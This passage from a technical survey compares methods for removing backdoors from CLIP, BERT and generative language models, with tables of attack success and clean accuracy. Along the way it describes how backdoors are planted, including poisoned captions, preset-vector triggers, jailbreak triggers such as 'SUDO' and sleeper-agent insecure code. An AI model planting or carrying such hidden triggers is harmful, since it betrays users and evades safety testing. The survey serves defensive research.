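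$$L_{\text{CLIP}} - \tfrac12\big(\mathbb{1}[S_{\text{image}}\le\tau]\,S_{\text{image}} + \mathbb{1}[S_{\text{text}}\le\tau]\,S_{\text{text}}\big)$$

where $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. The second part pushes each encoder away from its old output until the distance passes the threshold $\tau$. It then switches off, and ordinary training restores the model's performance.

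The default threshold of 2.15 corresponds to an average cosine similarity of $1-2.15/2$, or about −0.08, between the old and repaired image vectors, so the two are on average slightly more than a right angle apart. PAR moves all the image vectors, including the clean ones that *Mudjacking* is designed to keep in place. Zero-shot classification can still work because the text vectors move too, but clients would have to retrain any heads they had trained on the old image vectors.

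The loss alone doesn't guarantee that training will remove the backdoor. Rotating all image and text vectors together by a right angle would bring both distances to 2 but leave every image-text similarity unchanged, including the similarity between images of triggered dogs and the word "banana". PAR relies on training to change the vectors less uniformly, so that clean pairs restore the ordinary associations and nothing restores the trigger's. Whether this happens must be tested experimentally.

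Singh and colleagues planted backdoors by training OpenAI's CLIP on 400,000 captioned images, 2,000 of them poisoned, with "banana" as the target. The table shows attack success rates on ImageNet for two versions of CLIP, one with a convolutional image encoder (ResNet-50) and one with a small vision transformer (ViT-B/32).

| Trigger | ResNet-50, before | CleanCLIP | PAR | ViT-B/32, before | CleanCLIP | PAR |
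|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise patch | 99.2% | 14.5% | 6.3% | 89.9% | 6.4% | 0.1% |
| Striped patch | 99.8% | 62.3% | 42.4% | 99.1% | 86.8% | 50.1% |
| Noise over the image | 99.4% | 19.5% | 0.0% | 50.9% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| Stripes over the image | 95.6% | 61.8% | 0.1% | 99.8% | 15.2% | 0.1% |
| Triangles over the image | 85.7% | 48.7% | 10.3% | 99.7% | 91.4% | 15.9% |
| "Watermarked" text | 95.6% | 42.4% | 18.1% | 99.8% | 62.9% | 37.3% |
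| BadCLIP patch | 98.8% | 40.1% | 30.4% | 95.0% | 19.6% | 18.2% |

PAR had the lowest attack success rate in every row, at about the same clean accuracy as CleanCLIP. For the text trigger on ResNet-50, clean accuracy was 56.9% before repair, 53.3% after CleanCLIP and 53.4% after PAR. But PAR still left attack success rates of 42% and 50% for the striped patch, which is hardly a repair, and the team had chosen its threshold on the ResNet-50 model with that same trigger. A higher threshold removes more of the backdoor but lowers clean accuracy further.

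Some of PAR's advantage comes from its learning-rate schedule, which starts high to change the model quickly. With CleanCLIP's schedule, PAR left 25.4% attack success for the trigger that puts stripes over the whole image, instead of 0.1%. PAR also depends on particular distortions, though less than CleanCLIP does. It uses mild ones, Gaussian noise and small cut-out patches, and without the noise, attack success for the same trigger was 18.7%.

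ImageNet tests can also understate how much of a backdoor survives. After PAR, the ViT-B/32 model with the triangle trigger put 15.9% of triggered ImageNet images in the target class. But when the same model retrieved the five most similar captions for each image in COCO, a set of everyday photographs with captions, a banana caption was among them for 91.5% of triggered images. Five captions give the attacker more chances than one class label, but the backdoor would still work against someone using CLIP for image search.

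PAR also lowered the ImageNet accuracy of a never-poisoned ResNet-50 model, from 59.6% to 54.3%, a slightly larger drop than on most of the poisoned ones.

A defender who doesn't trust any captioned data can generate their own. With 250,000 synthetic images and captions, PAR cut attack success on ViT-B/32 to 15.9% for the striped patch and 5.9% for the text trigger, both lower than with real images. ImageNet accuracy was four to seven points lower than with real images, but caption retrieval on COCO was as good or better.

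### Unlearning poisoned pairs from the training data

The methods so far never need an example of the trigger. Unlearning does, and the simplest place to find one is the poisoned training data, if the defender has it. Liang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Unlearning Backdoor Threats*, consider someone who runs a training platform and can inspect what users upload. The method, UBT, has four steps:

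1. Use a clean CLIP model to find training pairs whose image and caption don't match well. A dog photo with a banana caption is one of these, but so are many badly captioned web images.
2. Train the poisoned model further on the suspicious pairs, to strengthen the backdoor.
3. Rank the suspicious pairs by how similar the strengthened model now finds image and caption. The pairs at the top are the likeliest to carry the trigger, so they become the forget set.
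4. Train the poisoned model to make image and caption in the forget set less similar. Scores for how much each token (a word or part of a word) contributes to the backdoor confine this to part of the caption.

The published formula for the second step would lower the similarity instead of raising it, so it presumably contains a sign error.

On ViT-B/32 with 1,500 poisoned pairs among 500,000, UBT reduced attack success to 0.00% for BadNets, 0.08% for Blended, 0.27% for SIG and 2.81% for SSBA, whose trigger differs from image to image. With CleanCLIP, attack success ranged from 2.24% to 48.48%. UBT lowered clean accuracy by at most about two points, while CleanCLIP lowered it by three to four.

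The focus on tokens contributed little. Without it, the four rates were 0.01%, 0.16%, 0.25% and 4.33%. Most of the benefit came from having real poisoned pairs to unlearn. The method also requires a clean CLIP model, so it suits a defender whose clean model was backdoored during further training. Such a defender could often just go back to the earlier version.

### InverTune: finding the target first

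Someone who has only the finished model must reconstruct the trigger. Neural Cleanse does this for a classifier by trying every class as the possible target, but CLIP can match an image with any sentence, so there is no fixed list of targets to try. *InverTune* narrows the search by first identifying the target.

The defender computes a universal adversarial perturbation, a single pattern that makes the model misclassify as many images as possible when added to all of them. In a backdoored model, the easiest wrong answer is usually the attacker's target, because the backdoor has already made many images easy to push in that direction. She compares how often each class occurs among the model's predictions with and without the pattern, and picks

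$$\hat c = \arg\max_c\,\big(P_{\text{pattern}}(c)-P_{\text{clean}}(c)\big)$$

With a BadCLIP backdoor aimed at "mushroom", that class's share rose by 97.23 percentage points. The next largest rise was 2.13 points, for "agaric", a kind of mushroom. The result was less clear for other attacks. With WaNet, mushroom's share rose by 26.38 points and agaric's by 25.99.

The defender has to supply a list of possible targets, and the team used ImageNet's 1,000 classes. The repair still works if the method is given a class similar to the true target, but it largely fails with an unrelated one. Attack success after repair was 0.49% with the correct class, 0.97% with the similar class "agaric", and 78.88% with "bee". An attacker who chose a target unlike anything on the list, such as a company's name, might therefore escape the repair.

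Next, the defender searches for a mask and a pattern, as in Neural Cleanse. The search rewards similarity to the target's text and penalises large masks, visible changes to the image and large shifts in its vector. Across six attacks, the recovered triggers made the model match 76% to 91% of images to the target. They didn't always look like the original triggers, but they worked in much the same way.

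The last step uses the recovered trigger to find the neurons involved. For each layer, the defender compares average activations on clean and triggered images:

$$\frac{\|\mu_{\text{clean}}-\mu_{\text{trigger}}\|}{\|\mu_{\text{clean}}\|}$$

The defender selects the layers where this ratio is more than one standard deviation above the mean. K-means then splits the neurons in each layer into two groups by how much the trigger changes them, and she retrains only the group that changes more. Training lasts 200 steps on a single batch of 64 images. One loss trains these neurons to respond alike with and without the trigger, and a second keeps the similarities between clean images and their texts close to their old values. Without the second loss, clean accuracy fell to 0.12%.

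For the BadCLIP backdoor on ResNet-50, the team reports these results on ImageNet:

| Repair | Clean accuracy | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 58.32% | 98.36% |
| Ordinary training | 54.16% | 86.03% |
| CleanCLIP | 54.18% | 75.17% |
| PAR | 50.95% | 17.78% |
| InverTune | 55.25% | 0.49% |

According to the paper's abstract, attack success fell by an average of 97.87 points and clean accuracy by an average of 3.07 points across advanced attacks, but both numbers match the result for BadCLIP alone. Across all six attacks, attack success fell by an average of 89.88 points, to about 0.3%, and clean accuracy fell by about 2.6 points.

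The comparison probably favours InverTune. Its trigger search used 50,000 ImageNet training images, which resemble the test images, while the other methods trained on captioned web images. The team also changed PAR's learning rates because the original rates didn't reproduce PAR's published performance on the team's larger dataset. On ViT-B/32, they report 76.37% attack success for BadCLIP after PAR, whereas Singh and colleagues report 18.2%. The two tests used different targets and data, but a gap that large shows how much a baseline's results depend on who tunes it.

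InverTune's ablation skipped the trigger search and trained against the adversarial pattern from the first step, which left BadCLIP's success rate at 54.33%. Han and colleagues had found much the same problem with DECREE's triggers. The full InverTune method still worked when an attacker trained the backdoor to resist trigger recovery. The recovered trigger worked on only 63.51% of images, but the repair reduced attack success to 0.01%.

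### Subtracting the backdoor from the weights

Linear task decomposition starts with a step that looks like a mistake: the defender trains the backdoored model to respond to the trigger even more strongly. She records how the weights change and then moves them in the opposite direction. If $\theta_b$ holds the backdoored weights and $\theta_{b+t}$ the weights after the extra training on triggered images with the attacker's label, then

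$$\hat\tau_t = \theta_{b+t}-\theta_b, \qquad \hat\theta_c = \theta_b-\alpha\,\hat\tau_t$$

where $\hat\tau_t$ is the trigger vector, $\hat\theta_c$ holds the repaired weights and $\alpha$ sets how far to go. The team calls the method TBAR.

Suppose three weights, (2.0, 3.0, −1.0), connect three channels to the model's score for "banana", and the model labels an image "banana" when the score is positive. A dog photo with the trigger activates the channels at (0.1, 1.0, 0.5), which gives a score of 2.7. A real banana activates them at (1.0, 0, 0.2), which gives a score of 1.8. The extra training changes the weights to (2.06, 3.60, −0.70). The trigger vector is the difference between the new and old weights, (0.06, 0.60, 0.30).

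| $\alpha$ | Weights after subtraction | Score, dog with trigger | Score, real banana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (2.0, 3.0, −1.0) | 2.70 | 1.80 |
| 5 | (1.7, 0.0, −2.5) | −1.08 | 1.20 |
| 20 | (0.8, −9.0, −7.0) | −12.42 | −0.60 |

With $\alpha = 5$, the model classifies both images correctly. With $\alpha = 20$, it no longer recognises the banana, because the banana image shares two active channels with the triggered dog image. The defender therefore tries several values of $\alpha$ on a small validation set. If the two images shared no active channels, she could increase $\alpha$ without affecting the banana.

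The method relies on the hypothesis that CLIP's behaviours on clean and triggered images are nearly separate in its weights, so that moving along the trigger vector changes the output on triggered images and hardly affects clean ones. The team tested this by combining a clean vector and a trigger vector in various proportions, and found wide ranges in which each vector mainly affected its own kind of image. The test is partly circular because they defined the clean vector as what remained after subtracting enough of the trigger vector to bring attack success to zero.

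A transfer experiment gives more independent support. The team computed trigger vectors on a backdoored ImageNet model and subtracted them from models trained on other datasets with the same trigger. On SUN397, a scene dataset where the trigger had a different target, the BadNets success rate fell from 91.20% to 0.99%, so the vector seems to capture the response to the trigger more than the particular wrong answer.

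A defender who knows the trigger needs about 1,500 to 2,000 triggered examples. TBAR removed about 99% of the attack's success on average and kept 96% of the backdoored model's clean accuracy. A drop from 75% to 72%, for example, would count as keeping 96%.

When the trigger is unknown, the team recovers one with DECREE, adds it to clean images and takes the class the model predicts for them as the target. They keep increasing $\alpha$ for about ten steps after the recovered trigger stops working, because the real trigger tends to stop working later. They stop sooner if clean accuracy falls below a set limit. Each cell in the table gives clean accuracy, then attack success rate, for ViT-L/14 on ImageNet.

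| Attack | Before repair | Known trigger | Recovered trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 74.89% / 99.93% | 74.16% / 0.14% | 74.26% / 15.28% |
| Blended | 74.76% / 99.94% | 74.25% / 0.19% | 73.68% / 1.20% |
| WaNet | 74.76% / 99.80% | 74.08% / 0.19% | 74.42% / 0.00% |
| BadCLIP | 74.83% / 99.97% | 72.67% / 0.14% | No result |

On the smaller ViT-B/32, using recovered triggers brought attack success below 1% for the first three attacks but also lowered clean accuracy by up to six points. The most important missing result is for BadCLIP, the attack that best survives clean training. DECREE doesn't detect its backdoor, so TBAR works against it only if someone already has the trigger.

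A defender can also misidentify the backdoor's target class. With the SIG trigger, the recovered pattern made the backdoored model predict "television", but it had the same effect on a clean CLIP. The team identified the real target, "banana", by finding the class whose score differed most between the two models. This comparison requires a clean model of the same kind.

TBAR's evidence also comes from backdoors that attackers added to a pre-trained CLIP model by further training, and PAR's and InverTune's main tests have the same limit. A backdoor learned during pre-training might be harder to separate from everything else the model learned at the same time. Singh and colleagues did clean one model trained from scratch on poisoned data, cutting attack success from 91.3% to 0.0%, but that model classified only about 6% of ImageNet images correctly before cleaning.

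### What each repair needs, and what else it damages

People use CLIP for many tasks, so a repair that preserves ImageNet accuracy may still make it worse at other tasks. The TBAR paper reports zero-shot accuracy for ViT-B/32 models with a BadNets backdoor. On CIFAR100, a set of small images in 100 classes, accuracy was 63.84% before repair, 52.39% after ordinary training on clean pairs, 48.38% after CleanCLIP and 63.89% after TBAR. On SUN397, CleanCLIP lowered accuracy from 63.23% to 56.50%, and TBAR lowered it to 61.47%. A hundred thousand web captions cover much less than CLIP's original data, so a model fine-tuned on them probably forgets part of what they leave out.

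| Repair | Data | Knowledge of the trigger | Effect on another task |
|---|---|---|---|
| CleanCLIP | 100,000 or more clean pairs | None | 15 points lost on CIFAR100, 7 on SUN397 |
| PAR | 250,000 clean pairs, real or synthetic | None | 1 to 3 points lost on COCO retrieval |
| UBT | The poisoned training set and a clean CLIP | Finds triggered pairs in the training set | Not reported |
| InverTune | 50,000 clean images and a list of possible targets | Recovers the trigger | Between 1 point gained and 4 lost on COCO retrieval |
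| TBAR | About 1,500 triggered pairs and a validation set | Needs the trigger, or a recovered one | No loss on CIFAR100, 2 points lost on SUN397 |

In the last column, the figures for PAR and InverTune come from ResNet-50 models, and the others come from ViT-B/32 models backdoored with BadNets. COCO is also an easier test than CIFAR100 for methods that train on captioned photographs, so the column doesn't show that PAR does less damage than CleanCLIP. In Singh and colleagues' own tests, the two methods caused similar drops in performance on COCO.

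A defender can leave the encoder's weights frozen and use visual prompt tuning, which trains a few vectors added to the image patches that a transformer processes. Repulsive visual prompt tuning, from 2024, applies this to backdoored CLIP models, but *InverTune* reports that its settings need precise tuning. The backdoor also stays in the weights, as it does with InstantForget's filter.

None of the main comparisons in these CLIP papers includes fine-pruning. Singh and colleagues exclude classifier repairs because they need poisoned images, add parameters to the model or require a lot of clean data. Fine-pruning needs no poisoned images and adds no parameters, and a defender who can supply 250,000 pairs for PAR could use them for fine-pruning. Captions would also solve two problems that arose with image-only encoders, because the defender could use zero-shot accuracy to decide when to stop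 pruning and CLIP's own loss to retrain.

Of the repairs tested, InverTune's last step is the most similar to fine-pruning. Both select neurons by their activations, but fine-pruning removes neurons that are dormant on clean images, while InverTune retrains neurons that respond to a recovered trigger. InverTune's success therefore provides little evidence about whether a CLIP backdoor depends on dormant neurons.

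## Removing backdoors from language models

Text encoders carry backdoors in much the same way as image encoders. Google's BERT, a widely used text encoder, splits a text into tokens, puts a special classification token in front of them and outputs a vector for each token. To sort film reviews or catch spam, a user trains a head on the classification token's vector. Generative language models are harder to judge because their backdoors produce a kind of behaviour, such as complying with harmful requests, rather than a wrong class.

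### A preset vector instead of a target class

BadEncoder moves the embeddings of triggered images towards the embedding of a picture from a class that the attacker has chosen. Two 2021 attacks on text encoders don't require the attacker to know any class. In one of them, POR ("predefined output representation"), the trigger makes the encoder output a fixed vector $V$, such as a vector of ones, for the classification token. A classification head then receives the same vector for every triggered text, so it gives them all the same label.

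Shen, Ji and colleagues (2021), in *Backdoor Pre-trained Models Can Transfer to All*, plant this backdoor with two copies of a clean encoder, one of them frozen. Let $T_i$ be the vector of token $i$ in the copy under training, $T_i'$ its vector in the frozen copy, and token 0 the classification token. Training minimises

$$\text{clean text:}\;\sum_{i\ge 0}\text{MSE}(T_i,T_i') \qquad\quad \text{triggered text:}\;\text{MSE}(T_0,V)+\sum_{i\ge 1}\text{MSE}(T_i,T_i')$$

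where MSE is the mean squared difference. The frozen copy keeps the encoder's normal behaviour in place, and only the classification token's vector changes when the trigger appears.

The attacker can't know in advance which label a head will give $V$, because that depends on how the client trains it. She therefore plants several triggers, each with a different vector, and later tests which label each one produces.

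*Red Alarm for Pre-trained Models* (Zhang, Xiao and colleagues, 2021) presents NeuBA, which also ties triggers to preset vectors, but does so alongside the encoder's ordinary pre-training task. Its triggers for BERT are six rare symbols, such as ≈ and ⊗. The backdoor survived when the team fine-tuned all of BERT's weights on clean data for each task. On SST-2, a set of film reviews, the best triggers made the model classify 100% of negative reviews as positive and 93.0% of positive reviews as negative.

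The attack depended on rare triggers. When the triggers were tokens that appeared in the fine-tuning data, average attack success on a spam task fell below 20%. Fine-tuning does little to change a model's response to tokens that are absent from the data, just as it leaves dormant neurons in an image classifier mostly unchanged.

### Fine-pruning BERT

Fine-pruning should have a better chance against NeuBA and POR than against BadEncoder. NeuBA and POR map triggered text to a preset vector, which doesn't have to resemble the vector of any real text, so they can use neurons that are inactive on clean text. BadEncoder has to give triggered images vectors that resemble those of real images from the target class, so its backdoor is unlikely to use dormant channels in the image encoder's last layer.

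Zhang and colleagues tested fine-pruning on BERT classifiers with the NeuBA backdoor. They recorded activations in the attention and feed-forward layers, pruned the most dormant output neurons and fine-tuned the rest on the task's labelled data. They compared this with NAD, the guided form of fine-tuning, and with resetting the pooler, a small layer near BERT's output. Each table cell gives attack success for the two possible target labels.

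| Defence | Film reviews: positive / negative | Toxic posts: toxic / not toxic | Email: spam / not spam |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100.0% / 93.0% | 99.9% / 91.9% | 99.2% / 92.5% |
| Pooler reset | 58.0% / 7.2% | 26.6% / 75.9% | 26.7% / 1.9% |
| NAD | 100.0% / 99.7% | 10.7% / 62.6% | 100.0% / 98.6% |
| Fine-pruning | 8.7% / 12.5% | 9.3% / 44.6% | 2.1% / 2.0% |

Fine-pruning lowered clean accuracy on film reviews from 93.2% to 92.0%, so an ordinary error rate of 8% accounts for most of the remaining attack success there. Ordinary mistakes probably also explain a large part of the 44.6% attack success that remained on toxic posts, because a clean BERT labelled 30.4% of toxic posts as harmless under an attack that needs no backdoor.

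The team tried pruning between 10% and 60% of the neurons and chose the share for each dataset partly by how well the pruned model resisted the attack. A defender without the trigger can't measure that resistance, so she might get worse results. The procedure also uses one client's labels to repair that client's classifier, and it doesn't give a provider a clean encoder for all its clients.

Fine-pruning was less reliable on VGGNet, a convolutional image network with the same kind of backdoor. It left attack success at 82.1% for one class in a waste-sorting task. Resetting VGGNet's last layer had almost no effect, whereas resetting BERT's pooler helped in several cases. The team concludes that BERT's backdoor, unlike VGGNet's, is mainly in the top layers.

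### Repairing a text encoder for every client

Mudjacking repairs the encoder by training it to ignore a recovered trigger. It finds the trigger in a reported text by covering words instead of image regions. Liu and colleagues tested it on encoders with both backdoors, using film reviews and a hate-speech task.

| Backdoor | Task | Attack success before | Attack success after | Error rate on clean text after |
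|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeuBA | Film reviews | 100.00% | 24.34% | 20.32% |
| NeuBA | Hate speech | 100.00% | 18.28% | 18.72% |
| POR | Film reviews | 67.66% | 17.49% | 18.18% |
| POR | Hate speech | 99.92% | 17.07% | 17.22% |

These rates are close to what ordinary errors alone would produce in a two-class task, so the repaired encoders score about as well as clean ones would.

The 24.34% is not comparable with fine-pruning's 8.7% and 12.5% on the same reviews. Liu and his co-authors trained classification heads on a frozen encoder, and their classifiers were right only about 80% of the time, compared with 92% for the fine-pruned BERT. They ran fine-pruning only on an image encoder, so the two repairs have not been compared on text under equal conditions.

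### When the trigger moves to another class

Someone who fine-tuned a text classifier on poisoned data can unlearn the poisoned examples directly. Gradient ascent is the usual way, and *Trigger-Invariant Contrastive Unlearning for Backdoor Removal* analyses why it can leave the trigger active. Let $z_k$ be the classifier's score for class $k$, $p_k$ the resulting probability and $c$ the attacker's target. Following the gradient of the error $-\ln p_c$ upwards changes the scores by

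$$\Delta z_c=-\eta\,(1-p_c), \qquad \Delta z_k=+\eta\,p_k \;\;\text{for } k\ne c$$

Suppose a news classifier receives a triggered article about world affairs and assigns probabilities of 0.90 to Sports (the target), 0.07 to Business, 0.02 to World and 0.01 to Science. The step raises the score for Business 3.5 times as much as the score for World. After enough steps, the classifier will output "Business", which is still wrong. The paper calls this trigger shifting.

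Its alternative, TICU, trains the classifier to respond to a text in the same way with and without the trigger. If $p$ and $q$ are the probabilities for a clean text $x$ and its triggered version $x^t$, the defender minimises

$$L_{\text{clean}} + \text{KL}(p\,\|\,q)+\text{KL}(q\,\|\,p) + 0.1\,\big(1-\cos(h(x),h(x^t))\big) + 0.05\,\|\theta-\theta_b\|^2$$

$L_{\text{clean}}$ is the ordinary classification error. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ. The last term keeps the weights $\theta$ near $\theta_b$, their values before the repair. A small divergence limits the trigger's effect. If $\text{KL}(p\,\|\,q)$ is 0.02, for example, no class's probability can change by more than $\sqrt{0.02/2}=0.1$. This limit holds only for the texts and triggers on which the defender measures the divergence.

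The method finds those triggers by clustering the training texts and treating small, compact clusters as poisoned. It then extracts words, phrases or sentence structures that are unusually common in them. The paper doesn't measure how accurate this detection is, so a weak repair could come from a wrong trigger or from the training itself.

The tests cover 45 combinations of five models, three classification tasks and three attacks, whose triggers are rare words, a fixed phrase or an unusual sentence structure. The main measure is the gap in triggered accuracy between the repaired model and a model retrained on clean data alone. TICU had a smaller gap than the best competing unlearning method in 30 of the 45 cases. By attack success rate, it did better in only 17 cases, or 18 after correcting an apparent misprint that pairs a 60.30% success rate with a triggered accuracy of 95.29%.

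Attack success alone can make a repair look less effective than it is. After TICU, the sentence-structure attack on BERT still succeeded 47.55% of the time on the hate-speech task, but accuracy on triggered text was 74.65%, almost the same as the 74.77% of the model retrained on clean data. The attack paraphrases the whole text, and the paraphrase seems to confuse even a clean model.

Other cases were real failures. With Mistral 7B on news topics, the same attack still succeeded 69.07% of the time, and accuracy on triggered inputs was 46.80%, against 78.50% for the retrained model. The best competing method did no better.

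The gap is a flawed measure because it also penalizes a model that beats the retrained one. With BERT on news topics and the sentence-structure attack, TICU had a triggered accuracy of 80.60%, higher than the retrained model's 78.26% and the competing method's 77.43%, but the competing method had the smaller gap.

### Backdoors that change behaviour

A generative model has no target class, so the attacker has to specify a set of prompts and a behaviour. Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *From Poisoned to Aware*, define attack success as

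$$\text{attack success rate}=\mathbb{E}_{c\in C,\;r\sim\pi(\cdot\mid c\oplus t)}\big[\Psi(r)\big]$$

Here $C$ is the set of prompts on which the backdoor should work, $c\oplus t$ is a prompt with the trigger added, and $r$ is model $\pi$'s response. $\Psi(r)$ is 1 if the response shows the behaviour and 0 otherwise. For a jailbreak backdoor, $C$ contains harmful requests and $\Psi$ is 1 if the model complies. If it complies with 80 of 100 such requests with the trigger added, attack success is 80%.

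The same rate measured without the trigger is the baseline, since a model may comply with some harmful requests anyway. Triggered accuracy has no exact counterpart, because a prompt can have many acceptable responses. Researchers instead test general ability with exam questions and check whether the repaired model now refuses harmless requests.

In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger, Denison and colleagues planted backdoors of this kind, including one that made a model write insecure code when the trigger appeared. Standard safety training did not remove them. It teaches a model to refuse harmful prompts, but those prompts rarely contain the trigger, so training rarely activates the behaviour it needs to correct. A model can therefore pass its safety tests with the backdoor intact.

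Training on prompts that contain the trigger avoids this problem, but the defender has to find the trigger first. GCG, a gradient-based search for a string of tokens that produces a given output, often finds strings that produce the output but don't resemble the attacker's trigger. Such strings may be enough to show that a model is vulnerable but, as with image encoders, are often not enough for unlearning the backdoor.

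### Training a model to state its trigger

Shen and colleagues use the poisoned model itself to propose triggers. Asking it directly doesn't work, because a model that has learned to produce a behaviour after a trigger usually can't name the trigger when given a description of the behaviour. This is known as the reversal curse. Further training on reversed examples, in which the model is given a response and must produce the prompt, barely helped. Even the best of 200 guesses had an average overlap with the true trigger of 0.042 or less, where 1 is a perfect match.

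The team therefore adds reinforcement learning, which makes outputs with high rewards more likely:

1. Train the poisoned model on its fine-tuning data together with reversed copies of the examples.
2. Show it a prompt without the trigger, such as a harmful request, and ask it to propose a trigger that would make it comply. Sample eight proposals.
3. Add each proposal to ten other prompts, run them through a frozen copy of the model from step 1, and measure how often the unwanted behaviour appears.
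4. Reward proposals that work, with a bonus for short ones, and update the model.

If a proposal works in a share $R_{\text{attack}}$ of the ten trials and has a length score of $R_{\text{length}}$, its reward is

$$R=\frac{R_{\text{attack}}+R_{\text{attack}}\cdot R_{\text{length}}}{2}$$

The length score is 1 for a single token and falls by 0.025 for each further token, up to 20. A five-token proposal has a length score of 0.9, so if it works in nine of ten trials, its overall score is (0.9 + 0.9·0.9)/2 = 0.855. A one-token proposal that never works scores 0.

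Early in training, almost none of the triggers the model proposes work, so it has little to learn from. The method keeps successful proposals in a buffer and reuses them in later steps. In one run without the buffer, the model proposed the correct trigger 13 times but still didn't settle on it. With the buffer, the reward for a jailbreak backdoor triggered by "SUDO" rose to about 0.8 within roughly 20 steps. Across five backdoors, average overlap with the true trigger ended between 0.54 and 1. The lowest score was for a trigger of ten repeated characters, for which the model proposed five of the same character.

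The paper describes the result as self-awareness, but the procedure is also a trial-and-error search in which the model generates the guesses. Reinforcement learning failed without the reversed examples, which is the best evidence that the guesses draw on something stored in the model.

To repair the model, the team adds the five best proposals to harmful prompts, pairs those prompts with safe responses and retrains on them. This is relabelling, with a safe response in place of a correct class. The table compares attack success after this repair and after two alternatives. One is the same training with GCG's triggers, and the other is BEEAR, which searches for a harmful change in the model's internal vectors rather than for words.

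| Backdoor | Before | BEEAR | GCG trigger | Stated trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complies with harmful requests | 79.39% | 18.23% | 73.87% | 4.74% |
| The same, planted with harmless examples | 67.26% | 41.96% | 49.37% | 5.10% |
| Ignores the limits in its instructions | 85.41% | 0.54% | 69.73% | 4.86% |
| Produces gibberish | 100.00% | 2.00% | 100.00% | 4.50% |
| Writes insecure code (sleeper agent) | 53.64% | 48.18% | 36.36% | 0.00% |

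BEEAR had the lowest attack success on two backdoors, but on the gibberish backdoor, the model's score on MMLU-Pro, a set of exam questions, dropped from 39.67% to 11.87%. With stated triggers, the score stayed at 39.33%.

With stated triggers, the model with the second backdoor scored lower on XSTest, which checks whether a model refuses harmless requests, falling from 86.80% to 70.40%. It also complied with only 2.25% of harmful requests that had no trigger, down from 14.25%. Some of the drop in attack success may therefore come from the model refusing more requests of all kinds.

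The defender must know which behaviour to look for, since the reward depends on recognising it. She also needs the poisoned fine-tuning data for the reversed examples and the final retraining. The method therefore suits a company that fine-tuned a model on data from its users, but not someone who downloaded a finished model. The tests used models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and the sleeper agent was a recreation in one of these models, not the original 2024 model.

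A defender can also use the stated triggers to filter incoming prompts. This filter classified between 89% and 100% of test prompts correctly, depending on the backdoor, but like other filters it leaves the backdoor in the model.

### Would pruning work on a generative model?

Neither Shen and his co-authors' comparison nor the TICU tests include fine-pruning, so they don't show whether its success on BERT carries over to larger models. Studies of where backdoors are located in a model offer some indirect evidence. *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (Bouger, Lasnier et al., 2026) reviews several that switch off attention heads, the parts of a transformer that pass information between tokens. In one of these studies, Miao Yu and colleagues (2025) found that switching off roughly 3% of the heads can suppress a backdoor.

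Those heads may also have other uses. Gaperon is a family of English and French models whose developers planted triggers that switch the output to French or German. Lasnier and colleagues found that the heads activated by these triggers largely overlap with those that normally determine the output language. Fine-pruning would tend to keep such heads because they are also active on clean text, and removing them could damage the model's normal handling of languages.

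### Unlearning one backdoor to suppress others

Unlike fine-pruning, all the unlearning methods above need the trigger, an approximation of it, or examples that contain it. Bouger and colleagues found that unlearning a known backdoor can also suppress others that were not included in the unlearning training. They tested six models of 1 to 8 billion parameters from the Llama, Qwen and Gaperon families, with up to eight backdoors in each. The eight backdoors switched the output to French or German, made its tone positive or negative, changed it to upper or lower case, or produced the fixed sentence "MY NAME IS BOB" or "MY NAME IS ALICE". Each trigger consisted of three uncommon words, such as "Jugaad Utepils Sisu" for French.

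To remove one backdoor, the team inserted its trigger into 1% of the training texts and left the text after it unchanged, so the model learned to continue the text as if the trigger weren't there. This took only 20 training steps. In the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, removing the German backdoor or either of the case backdoors also suppressed the French one. The same training without triggers left all the backdoors active, so the effect didn't come from ordinary forgetting. Scores on general benchmarks hardly differed between the two kinds of training.

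Removing one backdoor did not always remove the others. The two fixed-sentence backdoors almost always remained after the other kinds were removed, and removing "Bob" left the French backdoor nearly unchanged. Bouger and her co-authors suggest that a fixed sentence may depend on different or more robust parts of the model.

They also looked at which parts of the model each removal changes. For every attention head and feed-forward layer $\ell$, let $d_b(\ell)$ be the average cosine distance between its outputs before and after the removal of backdoor $b$, on prompts that contain $b$'s trigger. If $d_{b'}(\ell)$ is the same quantity, on the same prompts, for the removal of another backdoor $b'$, the difference between the two removals is

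$$\text{CASD}_{b',b}=\sum_\ell\big|d_{b'}(\ell)-d_b(\ell)\big|$$

Suppose a model has three components, and removing the French backdoor changes them by 0.30, 0.10 and 0.02. If removing the German backdoor changes them by 0.28, 0.12 and 0.02 on the same prompts, the absolute differences add up to 0.04. If removing the "Bob" backdoor changes them by 0.02, 0.03 and 0.25, the total is 0.58. When this total was smaller, removing the other backdoor tended to leave less of the French one. The rank correlation between the total and how much of the French backdoor remained was about 0.9 in the Llama and Qwen models and about 0.7 in Gaperon.

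Some of this correlation is expected, because a model that no longer switches to French must process the French trigger differently than before, whichever training caused the change. Defenders also can't use the measure to detect an unknown backdoor, because computing it requires removing that backdoor first.

Bouger and colleagues propose that a defender plant backdoors and then remove them, in the hope of also removing an attacker's. The Gaperon results come closest to testing this, because the language triggers were introduced during pre-training and the team added the other backdoors later. In the larger Gaperon model, removing the added lower-case backdoor weakened the language backdoors.

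All the triggers in the main tests had the same form, so the models may have learned only to ignore three odd words in the middle of a text. When the team replaced the trigger for positive tone with a row of ten owl emojis, removing the French backdoor had little effect on the emoji backdoor, although removing the emoji backdoor did weaken the French one. Transfer was stronger with a higher learning rate and with more trigger examples in the training data, but the team didn't test whether either would help against a trigger of a different form. The paper acknowledges that an attacker who knows about the defence could also design a backdoor whose removal requires unusual changes to the model.

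## Checking whether the repair lasts

When the attack success rate is low after a repair, the repair may have erased the backdoor, so that the model handles triggered inputs as a never-poisoned model would. Or it may only have suppressed the backdoor, so that the original trigger no longer works but a slightly different trigger, or a little more training, brings the behaviour back.

Suppose a channel in a backdoored model outputs 2.1 on triggered images and 0 on all others. The model doubles that output, subtracts 1, and labels the image "truck" if the resulting score is positive. A triggered image scores 3.2. A repair that makes the model subtract 5 instead of 1 lowers the score to −0.8, and the attack fails. But the channel still responds to the trigger, so a stronger trigger that raises its output to 2.6 gives a score of 0.2, and the model labels the image "truck" again.

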